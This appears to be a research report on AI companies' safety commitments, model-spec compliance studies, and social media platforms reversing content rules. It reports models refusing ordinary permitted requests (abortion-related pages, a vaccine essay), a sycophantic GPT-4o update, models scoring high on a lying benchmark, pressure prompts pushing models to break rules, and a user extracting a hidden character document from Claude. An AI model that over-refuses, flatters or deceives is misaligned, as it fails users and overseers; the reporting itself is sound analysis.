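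The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Westphal and Zajac similarly found that early adopters of executive pay plans were more likely to mean them. But the first group also contained most of the largest AI developers, which had more to publish and more staff to publish it.

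Scores varied greatly between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which doesn't fit the individual companies' scores.) The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got full scores because they didn't generate any.

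Wang and colleagues scored disclosure, which most of the commitments did not require, so the scores should not be read as a rate of broken promises. A company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the promise to protect weights meant little for them. A company could also earn a point for one constructive step even if its other actions undermined the goal. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

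The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because the companies might have done the same without them. Few of the indicators are hard to satisfy. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that outsiders can verify. These would make a study like theirs easier, but xAI broke a limit that was both precise and verifiable.

### What the surviving clauses share

Companies kept three of the ten clauses when tested: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, its limits on military use, and OpenAI's rule about pausing training. All three cases were public, as the ceremony view would predict. But xAI published its own failing score, so publicity doesn't guarantee that a company will comply. Two of the three clauses are Anthropic's, but Anthropic also removed two of the other seven, its promises to define ASL-4 and to pause, so the evidence that the company matters more than the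 clause is mixed.

A more promising sign that a commitment will bind is that the company knows how to comply. Anthropic had the classifiers it needed for ASL-3, and it could respect its military limits by saying no. OpenAI could stop a training run for two weeks. By contrast, Anthropic didn't know how to build the safeguards that its old pause clause required. OpenAI had neither adequate internal monitoring for GPT-5.3-Codex nor a good test of autonomy. The warning-sign tests for ASL-4 may not have been feasible either.

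On that count, companies could have complied with seven of the ten clauses, and the three they kept are all among those seven. This is only weak evidence that feasibility affected which clauses they kept. If it made no difference, all three would still be feasible ones 29% of the time by chance (35 of the 120 ways to choose three clauses from ten). If Anthropic could have written the ASL-4 tests, eight clauses were feasible and the figure rises to 47%.

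A company's ability to keep a commitment clearly doesn't guarantee that it will. Google and OpenAI could have kept their military restrictions by turning down work. xAI could have brought Grok 4 Fast well under the limit by adding one line to its instructions and requiring the model to reason.

The sample is small, but a worse problem is that it misses promises kept quietly. If a company holds a model back for ten days to finish a test that its framework requires, nobody reports it. Kept promises are therefore probably more common than the sample's three in ten, and the ones that outsiders hear about are unusual. The labels are also debatable, since someone who accepts OpenAI's and Google's explanations would count five clauses as kept. The cases do show that companies sometimes keep a voluntary promise after it becomes costly, and that precise wording isn't enough to make them keep it. But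 there are too few cases to show which features make a clause last.

The table sets out the ten clauses, with the limited release of Mythos Preview added for comparison.

| Company and clause | What made it costly | What the company did | Its explanation | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: release only if the model lies less than 50% of the time on MASK | Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% in August 2025 | Released it, then released Grok 4 Fast at 63% without reasoning | A coding model, not a general assistant; none for Grok 4 Fast | Repeated in December 2025, removed in June 2026 |
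| OpenAI: safeguards against misbehaviour by High cybersecurity models | Launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Released it without all the safeguards that critics say it owed | Needed only for models with long-range autonomy; wording ambiguous | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google: new evaluations after a material improvement | Launch of the updated Deep Think, February 2026 | Released it, citing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro | Same underlying model; additional tests run | New version of the framework in April 2026 |
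| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Launch of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Launched without the detailed tests promised in 2023 | The 2023 policy was outdated | Already removed in October 2024 |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for more dangerous models | Launch of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Activated them | A precaution, as it could not rule out the risk | Security standard narrowed about a week before |
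| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Pentagon demand for all lawful uses, early 2026 | Refused, and became a designated supply chain risk | Models too unreliable; surveillance undemocratic | Limits kept in the dispute |
| OpenAI: no military use | Opportunities for national security work | Dropped the ban | Some of this work fits its mission | Removed in January 2024; rule against developing weapons kept |
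| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Military contracts and competition over AI | Left a $10 billion bidding contest in 2018, later dropped the pledge | Democracies should lead in AI | Removed in February 2025 |
| OpenAI: safeguards during development of Critical models | Astra may have reached the threshold, August 2026 | Paused about two weeks of training | The framework required it | Rewrite announced the same day |
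| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Thresholds approaching that it saw no way to meet | Removed the clause, then delayed training by at least six weeks in November 2026 | Pausing alone may not make the world safer; the later delay is voluntary | Since April 2026, "free to" pause but not obliged to |
| Anthropic: no clause | Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 2026 | Restricted access to selected organisations | Defenders should have time to fix flaws | Access widened in June 2026 |

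## Model specifications checked against model behaviour

Companies made most of the decisions behind those ten clauses in private, so outsiders had to rely on what the companies disclosed. A model specification, by contrast, governs behaviour that anyone with access to the model can observe. If OpenAI writes that its models shouldn't lecture users, a researcher can send a model a thousand requests, count the responses that lecture, and repeat the test after the next revision.

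Some clauses cannot be checked this way. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI points to its commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, but nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers what its maker rewarded in training. Chan writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that users may not recognise when a model has manipulated them, and that tests can miss faults that appear only in extremely long conversations.

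### How the two documents have changed

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. The table lists the main versions since then, and its entries from September 2025 onwards come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | New structure; more emphasis on intellectual freedom |
| September 2025 | New order of authority; rules for agents that act on a user's behalf; a new style of refusal |
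| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a new rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model |
| December 2025 | Extra protections for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clearer rules on how models relate to teenagers and handle false premises; a new section on models' capabilities and limits; old guidance for pre-reasoning models removed |

OpenAI keeps its model specification in a public code repository, with an archive of every version since February 2025, so anyone can compare versions to see what changed. This isn't possible for most safety frameworks. The release notes don't list every change. For example, the August 2026 entry ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits".

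One of the rewritten rules decides whose instructions take priority when they conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, gives the order then as "Platform > Developer > User > Guideline > Untrusted Text". In September OpenAI changed it to "Root → System → Developer → User → Guideline". Previously, OpenAI's fixed rules had the same authority as system messages, the instructions that it can add to a conversation. Now the root rules come first, so no instruction in a conversation can override them, even one from OpenAI. OpenAI clearly announced this tightening.

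OpenAI loosened its rule on refusals. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the early 2025 wording, under which a refusal should usually be "kept to a sentence", with a brief apology and no preaching. In September OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completion, in which a model gives whatever help it safely can. OpenAI has kept some positions unchanged. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's example of a model that should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. OpenAI was still using that example in March 2026.

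Anthropic's constitution changed more abruptly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the company published the original in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. The original was a short list of principles, while the new one, according to the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways.

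Anthropic also made a few rules stricter. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) mentions hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, and *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (Semafor, 2026) contrasts the new constraints with the softer guidelines of earlier versions. In other areas, Anthropic now relies more on Claude's judgement, so the new text often has no earlier clause to compare it with.

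Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the drafts in between. In late November 2025 Richard Weiss, a user, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) of a document describing its intended character. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the document was real. The constitution Anthropic published two months later was more than twice as long.

### How closely models follow the text

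Ahmed and colleagues audited 16 models in 2025. They divided three companies' documents into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts for each. For the main result, each company's models answered the prompts about that company's document, and the same models judged whether the answers complied. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

Google's score is the least informative because it was based on a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, and Chan says it is unclear whether those rules still apply. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so the scores don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

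OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test used 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
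| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that did the grading also got the best score. That may be a coincidence, but the test is worth repeating with another company's grader. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are mostly simple and the scores don't weight rules by importance. They also judged older models against text that OpenAI had revised after training them. The public prompts don't yet cover agents, so they leave out the September 2025 rules about when an agent should stop and ask for approval.

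Zhang and colleagues wrote harder prompts, in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Three models from different companies judged the answers of five OpenAI models by majority vote. All five models complied with the specification in 76% of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, but in only 18% of the scenarios where their answers differed most.

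All five models failed in 1% of the random scenarios and 5% of the high-disagreement ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that shared failures often indicate a contradiction in the text. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits OpenAI's principles on factual accuracy but conflicts with its promise to present views from across the spectrum. The judges agreed on only about 70% of answers, so many of the verdicts are debatable.

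A model can also fail because a rule is badly written. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, even though following the rule strictly would have defeated its purpose.

### Firm rules and defaults

OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. The evidence that models follow the hard rules more reliably is weak, even though these rules cover the most dangerous behaviour.

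Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against both companies' documents. They classed rules with "must" as firm and rules with "should" as soft, a distinction that overlaps with OpenAI's but isn't the same. They tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers.

GPT-4o violated the firm rules in OpenAI's Model Spec in 58 of 160 answers (36%), and broke 71% of those rules at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the firm rules in Anthropic's constitution, and a Claude Sonnet model did so in 3 of 87 answers. But the constitution seems easier to follow. The Claude models broke OpenAI's firm rules about 19% of the time, and models from unrelated companies also scored better on the constitution than on the Model Spec.

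A rough comparison with the overall scores suggests that firm wording made little difference on the Model Spec. GPT-4o fell 33% short of full compliance across all the rules, against its 36% violation rate on the firm ones. For Haiku both figures were about 19%. On the constitution, Haiku fell about 6% short overall but had no firm violations, so there the firm rules did hold better. (The overall scores give firm rules extra weight and count borderline answers as half a violation, so small differences mean nothing.)

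Rhodes and Singer probably overstate how often models break firm rules. They left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited material, and models usually follow such rules most reliably. Their method also dropped qualifications from some rules, which made the rules stricter than the companies intended. The results also depend on the judge. On a smaller set of answers, GPT-4o's rate of firm violations ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% across three judges.

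A sample run in *model spec evals*, the code for OpenAI's test, also does not support the idea that models follow hard rules best. GPT-4o mini complied with the spec on 61% of the prompts for "Stay in bounds", which contains many of the hard rules, compared with 70% for style and 39% for doing good work. It is a small, old model, and newer ones do better.

Age doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's failures, though the version tested was sixteen months older than the text. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released four months after the text, still violated 32% of OpenAI's firm rules on a matched set of prompts. GPT-4o violated 42%, and Anthropic's two Claude models violated 22% and 23%.

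### Refusals that changed without an announcement

These studies each compare models with one version of a text. Detecting changes in behaviour requires asking the same questions repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman to do this, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks, the system asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. It counted refusals by searching for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat".

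In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. Other changes came with no announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for requests about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for requests about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI's notes on its September revision of the Model Spec mention neither subject.

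The percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because GPT-5's 20% was only two pages. Models also answer inconsistently. When Dai and colleagues repeated some requests 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular checks. It always refused the page on the history of abortion and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion refusals probably did increase.

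Dai and colleagues' system detects changes in behaviour, though they describe it as able to detect unannounced policy changes. They note that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but say they can only speculate about a connection. Somebody at OpenAI may have decided to be more cautious, or an update meant for something else may have changed the behaviour as a side effect. Some of GPT-5's refusals were error messages, which could have come from a separate filter. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so a new filter could change what users see without any change to the Spec.

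### Which changes first

If a company revises a rule and its next model changes in the same direction, the text may have guided the training. OpenAI says it usually aims to keep the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models, so revisions should often precede matching changes in behaviour. But models also improve in general, so a later model might have followed the new rule even without the revision.

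Comparing compliance with a revised rule to compliance with unchanged rules would help separate the revision's effect from general improvement between models. Suppose compliance with the new wording rises from 60% in the old model to 85% in the next, while compliance with unchanged rules rises from 70% to 80%. General improvement might account for 10 of the 25 points, leaving 15 that the revision could explain. None of the four compliance studies makes this comparison.

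In at least two cases OpenAI changed the model before it changed the Model Spec. It released GPT-5, with its new approach to refusals, in August 2025 and revised the Spec's refusal rule on 12 September. On 3 October it announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and on 27 October it expanded the matching guidance. This order suggests the Spec partly records decisions OpenAI has already carried out. OpenAI largely acknowledges this, describing much of the writing as a summary of its other work on behaviour and safety.

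The order of publication can mislead, however, because a company may train a model on a draft before publishing it. Weiss recovered such a draft from Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who looked only at publication dates would have concluded that Claude's behaviour came before the constitution. OpenAI may also have had internal drafts of its refusal and distress rules before it trained the models.

A company may have an innocent reason for changing only the text. OpenAI has removed guidance that newer models no longer need, such as advice to show their work before answering hard calculations. Chan worries that a company might instead respond to public pressure by editing the document and leaving the model alone. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes changes the company adopted after surveying over 1,000 people about how its models should behave. A researcher could test models from before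 and after those changes on the revised clauses to see whether the survey affected the models' behaviour as well as the text.

When a model's behaviour changes but its published specification does not, either training has gone wrong or something other than the published text is guiding the model. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec, and OpenAI blamed how it had weighted feedback in training. The Model Spec evidently hadn't prevented the mistake, but it gave users a standard to cite when they complained. The abortion refusals are harder to classify because OpenAI never explained them.

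### Whether the text governs training

The most direct evidence that a specification affects behaviour comes from the companies' accounts of their training. Anthropic says it trains Claude on documents that fit the constitution, example answers to difficult questions and a range of reinforcement learning tasks. In its experiments, all three reduced misbehaviour in test situations unlike those in training. Outsiders can't inspect the whole process, but these accounts are stronger evidence than a change in behaviour that happens at about the same time as a change in the specification.

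If a company's document governs training, the company's model should also follow it better than other models do. Rhodes and Singer found hardly any such advantage. After adjusting for the difficulty of each document, the two Claude models did 3.8 and 2.5 points better on their own document than expected, and GPT-4o did 2.7 points worse. All three results were consistent with no effect.

Averages may hide the effect, though, because much of each document describes things any well-behaved model would do. Rules specific to one company are more informative. Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude models followed the Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's models, but did badly on its rule about one-sentence refusals, which GPT models followed well. That rule and OpenAI's training were therefore probably connected, but OpenAI may have written down a habit its models already had. Anthropic's test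 of Claude Mythos Preview, described in *Constitutional Adherence*, concentrates on parts of the constitution where the prescribed behaviour differs from that of a generic well-behaved model.

A low score against a model specification doesn't show that a company was insincere. OpenAI points out that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently somewhere new. High scores are also weak evidence of sincerity, because a company can get one by changing the rule. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model to break the Model Spec, it says it works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec". Readers can use OpenAI's archive of the Spec to check whether a change in the text raised the score, by testing whether the same old model scores better against the new text than against the old.

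Chan also warns that pressure to publish compliance scores could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones, just as tracking broken promises might.

These studies use prompts to put pressure on the model, whereas a company's commitment is tested by commercial pressure. GPT-4o's compliance fell by 21 points when Rhodes and Singer's prompts pushed it to break the rules, while the Claude models' compliance barely changed. This shows how robust the models are, but it is little evidence of what either company would give up to keep a rule. OpenAI's October 2025 rule against encouraging emotional reliance would be a better test, because following it might reduce use of ChatGPT. Researchers could measure that behaviour every few weeks, as AI Watchman does for refusals, and see whether ChatGPT still follows the rule once OpenAI has a financial reason to relax it.

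## Reversals of content rules on social media platforms

Social media companies have been writing and revising voluntary safety rules for much longer than AI companies. The rules set out which posts a company will remove, label or show to fewer people, and applying them takes staff, software and money. Since 2022 several companies have dropped well-known rules. Outsiders can sometimes work out whether a company stopped enforcing a rule before it changed the text. If enforcement usually falls first, someone who waits for an edit to a safety policy will find out only after the company has begun to abandon it.

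### Twitter stopped enforcing before it changed the text

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. Around the same time, the company blocked most of its enforcement staff from using the software they relied on to punish accounts for misleading posts and hate speech. Time reported that the number of people with access had fallen from hundreds to about 15.

The Associated Press article *Twitter's pared-down staff struggles with misinformation* reports that Twitter wanted to reduce "insider risk" during the change of ownership. Automated enforcement and outside contractors carried on during the freeze, and staff could still act on posts that might lead to real-world harm. But shortly before the midterm elections, researchers told Twitter about three posts with debunked claims of election fraud, which were still up three days later.

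Musk tweeted that he hadn't made "any changes to Twitter's content moderation policies". This was true of the written policies, so a comparison of their versions would have supported his claim.

About a month later, Twitter added a sentence to its website saying that, from 23 November, it was "no longer enforcing" its policy on misleading information about Covid-19. According to CBS News' *Twitter stops enforcing its COVID misinformation policy* (2022), users noticed the sentence on the night of Monday, 28 November. A copy of the page saved on 26 November doesn't contain it, so Twitter seems to have stopped enforcing the policy at least three days before announcing it.

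Twitter cancelled the whole policy by adding one sentence to *Updating our approach to misleading information*, so a redline would show no deletions. The added notice is directly above the original 2020 announcement, which still contains the promise of new warning labels "starting today".

The company also cut safety staff after Musk bought it. X Corp., which owns the platform, later gave figures to Australia's online safety regulator, and eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* published them. The company cut its trust and safety staff by 30%, the moderators it employed directly by 52%, and its safety engineers by 80%. The median time to respond to users' reports rose by 20% for tweets and 75% for direct messages. The figures don't show how many of these people left before the Covid notice.

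Twitter similarly stopped keeping part of its promise under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation about three months before it left the code. It had signed this voluntary agreement before Musk arrived. In February 2023 it filed a progress report that the European Commission called "short of data", with nothing on its commitments to fact-checkers, according to Fox Business' *EU officials rebuke Twitter for failing to provide a full report*. The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023) notes that no other major platform filed an incomplete report, and that Twitter had lost its entire Brussels office. On 26 May the EU commissioner Thierry Breton announced that Twitter had left the code, according to DW's *EU* (2023).

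Twitter's enforcement had begun to slip before the change of owner that is the obvious explanation for its reversals. An EU evaluation from the spring of 2022 found that Twitter was reviewing hateful content more slowly than a year earlier and removing less of it. Most of the other companies in the evaluation had also got worse, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all stayed in the disinformation code when Twitter left. Falling enforcement can be an early warning of a reversal, but it probably gives many false alarms.

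### YouTube changed both on the same day

In December 2020 YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud or errors in past US presidential elections. On 2 June 2023 it ended the rule and stopped the removals. YouTube said in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* that it had removed tens of thousands of videos in two years, and that doing so might limit political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence". It kept its other election rules, such as the ban on misleading people about when and where to vote.

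Under Zhu's coding rules, this would count as an announced change, though YouTube did little to explain it. When a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2023) asked how the company had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson referred back to the statement. If YouTube had learned something from two years of removals, it could presumably have described it.

The post doesn't give monthly removal figures, so enforcement may have been falling before June without outsiders knowing. YouTube had no new owner or government to please, though it mentioned that the 2024 election campaigns were under way.

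### Meta rewrote its rules and removed fewer posts

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying outside organisations to check facts on its platforms in the United States. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that he gave the "recent elections" as a reason. Under the replacement, Community Notes, users write notes that add context to a post, and Meta publishes a note if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

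Here Meta announced the change well before putting it into practice. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that Meta began testing the notes that March and shut down the US fact-checking programme three weeks later, when the notes became public.

Meta rewrote its hate speech rules on the day of the announcement. The best record of this edit comes from Open Terms Archive, which saves successive versions of online services' terms. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) uses the archive to list the deletions and additions. Meta now explicitly allows users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It deleted its bans on describing women as household objects and on denying that a group of people exists.

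Schneider treats each deleted ban as a new permission, which may go slightly too far. After a company deletes an insult from its list of banned ones, its moderators might still apply a broader rule to it, whereas the explicit permissions clearly allow the content they describe.

Meta took down 7.4 million hateful posts in the first three months of 2024 and 3.4 million in the same period of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The 2025 figure was the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. But Meta had also stopped searching proactively for most kinds of rule-breaking posts, so the rewritten rule may not be the main cause of the drop.

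Over the same year, removals fell by 54% for hateful posts, 35% for bullying and 16% for spam. If less searching explains the falls for bullying and spam, the rewritten rule may explain some of the larger fall for hateful posts. The annual comparison doesn't show whether removals were already falling in late 2024, so enforcement could still have changed before the rule did.

Meta says it now makes fewer mistakes and that the amount of rule-breaking content has barely changed in most areas. In June 2026 the campaign group CCDH reported that threats and abuse against US lawmakers had risen after the changes. A Meta spokesman replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. Since January 2025 the estimate has not counted posts that the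 new rules allow, so it could stay flat even if posts that the old rules banned became more common. Checking this would require applying the 2024 rules to posts from 2026, which Open Terms Archive makes possible for anyone who can get a sample of the posts.

Meta has since moved towards ending fact-checking elsewhere. It asked its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out when it expands Community Notes. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board warned of risks in repressive countries, during some elections and in conflicts. It recommended that Meta submit its criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how it had applied them to each country. Meta replied in June, in *Community Notes PAO* (2026), that it intended to update the Board on "any criteria we consider", but it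 did not commit to the six-month schedule.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It hopes they will eventually replace fact-checking there, but it has set no date and the fact-checkers are still working. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America* quotes a complaint from the International Fact-Checking Network, which represents organisations that Meta pays, that the test includes countries that fit the Board's warnings, such as Venezuela and Nicaragua. The notes also appear on few posts so far. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites an analysis that found them on 3% of flagged Instagram posts, compared with 20.5% on X.

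### Which moved first

| Reversal | Practice | Text | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Covid misinformation | Most enforcement staff lost their tools in late October 2022 | Notice added in late November 2022 | Practice first |
| Twitter, EU code | Incomplete report in February 2023 | Left the code in May 2023 | Practice first |
| YouTube, past US elections | Removals stopped on 2 June 2023 | Rule dropped on 2 June 2023 | Together, by YouTube's account |
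| Meta, US fact-checking | Programme closed in spring 2025 | Announced on 7 January 2025 | Text first |
| Meta, hateful conduct | Fewer removals in early 2025 | Rewritten on 7 January 2025 | Unclear, probably together |

Twitter was the only company whose written rules changed after its enforcement did, perhaps because the companies made their decisions differently. Twitter's enforcement broke down in the confusion after the sale, and the company updated the rules on its website later. At Meta, the chief executive chose a new policy and the company carried it out. Five reversals at three companies are too few to establish this explanation, but they suggest that enforcement data are most useful when a company is losing staff or changing hands, and less useful when its leaders change their minds.

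An archive of the policy text would have captured Meta's rewrite in full, but it would have recorded the end of Twitter's Covid policy as a single sentence and missed the frozen tools. Amos and colleagues found the same limit when studying privacy policies.

### When the EU code was about to gain legal force

The EU code is closer to an AI safety framework than content rules are, because its commitments bind the companies themselves. It dates from 2018, and the EU strengthened it in 2022. Its 44 commitments cover subjects such as fact-checking, political advertising and researchers' access to data. Most consist of several measures, and each company chooses which measures to sign up to.

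On 1 July 2025 the code gained a formal role under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Participation is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check each year whether participating companies keep the commitments they chose. The European Commission describes the code as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of compliance with the DSA.

The companies knew this was coming when they submitted new lists of commitments that January. This resembles a natural experiment, because the same companies reconsidered the same promises when breaking them was about to become riskier. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the new lists with those from 2022 for eleven services. The organisation has also signed the code. Across the eleven services, the companies signed up to measures 845 times in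 2022 and 581 times in 2025, a drop of 31%.

| Area of the code | Average measures per service, 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Scrutiny of advert placement | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
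| Transparency centre | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
| Integrity of services | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Permanent taskforce | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

The companies mostly kept the measures about administering the code, such as filing reports and attending the taskforce, and cut the ones about disinformation itself. The ceremony view predicts this when a law penalizes breaking a promise.

Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped every measure on political advertising for a more ordinary reason: they no longer accept political adverts. Democracy Reporting International objects that a company still has to enforce such a ban, and it found political actors getting round TikTok's during the Romanian elections. Even without this category, the average would have fallen by 28%.

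The companies' other reasons were mostly weak. Google said that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, called them disproportionate to its level of risk, although its own 2024 assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high. When LinkedIn dropped measures for users, it also cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms like "media literacy" were too vague, which is the clearest sign that the audits mattered. The complaint may also be fair, since a vague promise causes a company few problems until an auditor has to decide whether the company has kept it.

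TikTok kept some fact-checking measures, but only on the condition that similar services did the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly tied some of their safety commitments to their rivals' conduct. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures and reserved the right to reconsider. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) still uses the list from January 2025.

This is a flawed experiment because Trump returned to office in the same month, and the companies may have been responding to him. The sizes of the cuts are some evidence against that explanation. Meta moved most publicly towards the new administration's views but cut its measures by only 13%, while Microsoft cut its own by 55% and accounts for nearly half of the total drop.

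The second comparison is within Meta, whose messaging apps, WhatsApp and Messenger, fall in principle outside the DSA. Meta cut the measures on these apps by 9%, compared with 15% on Facebook and Instagram. The direction of this difference fits the legal explanation, but a 15% cut would have removed only about four more measures from the two messaging apps.

Some companies had also not been keeping the commitments they later dropped. Mündges and Park's *But did they really?* (2024) examined the platforms' first reports, from early 2023, and found that the platforms had only partly met their reporting duties. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, accuses YouTube of never taking any real steps on fact-checking. YouTube had once reported agreements with fact-checkers it called "EU-based", but they worked in Myanmar,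 Brazil and Indonesia. EFCSN's members want platforms to pay for their work, so the network is not neutral. But its figures on LinkedIn come from Microsoft's reports, where the number of items that fact-checkers reviewed fell from 252 to 146 and then to 106. In these cases, withdrawing the commitment brought the text into line with what the company was already doing.

Google Search, by contrast, left the commitments before it changed its practice. It kept showing fact-checks in search results for about five months afterwards, and announced the end of the feature in June 2025. By Google's own count, people in the EU had been seeing these fact-checks more than 120 million times every six months. Anyone who read Google's new list of commitments in January would have had a useful warning that the feature might end.

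The quality of a company's cooperation with fact-checkers did not predict whether it would withdraw. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared the platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and concluded that cooperation was mostly for show. Fact-checkers who worked with Google and Meta generally rated the experience as good or fair, while TikTok's partners rated it as poor. Yet Google dropped its fact-checking measures and TikTok kept some. This evidence is weak because the survey covered only six agreements with Google and four with TikTok.

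### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

A platform's content rules restrict its users, so the nearest equivalent at an AI company is the usage policy. When Meta loosened its rules, users could say more, which many people sincerely think is an improvement, whereas an AI company that drops a promise to pause removes a restriction only on itself. A list of platform reversals therefore mixes retreats from safety with changes of mind about free speech, and it doesn't measure how often companies abandon safety promises.

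Enforcement is also much harder to observe at an AI company. Meta removes millions of posts every quarter and publishes the totals, whereas a model might cross a capability threshold once a year. The early signs at Twitter that would transfer best to AI companies concern capacity, such as how many people do the safety work, whether they still have the tools for it, and whether the company's reports arrive complete. Outsiders may struggle to get this information. Australia's regulator needed a legal notice to obtain X's staffing figures, and X still missed the deadline for some of its answers.

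Twitter's reversals followed a change of owner, and Meta's came just before a change of government. AI companies are also exposed to political change. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance a month after Meta's announcement, and Anthropic cited governments' turn towards economic growth as one reason for rewriting its safety policy. Sudden changes of owner have affected AI companies less so far. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public will bring in new owners, but thousands of shareholders are less likely than a single buyer to cut off safety staff's access to their tools.

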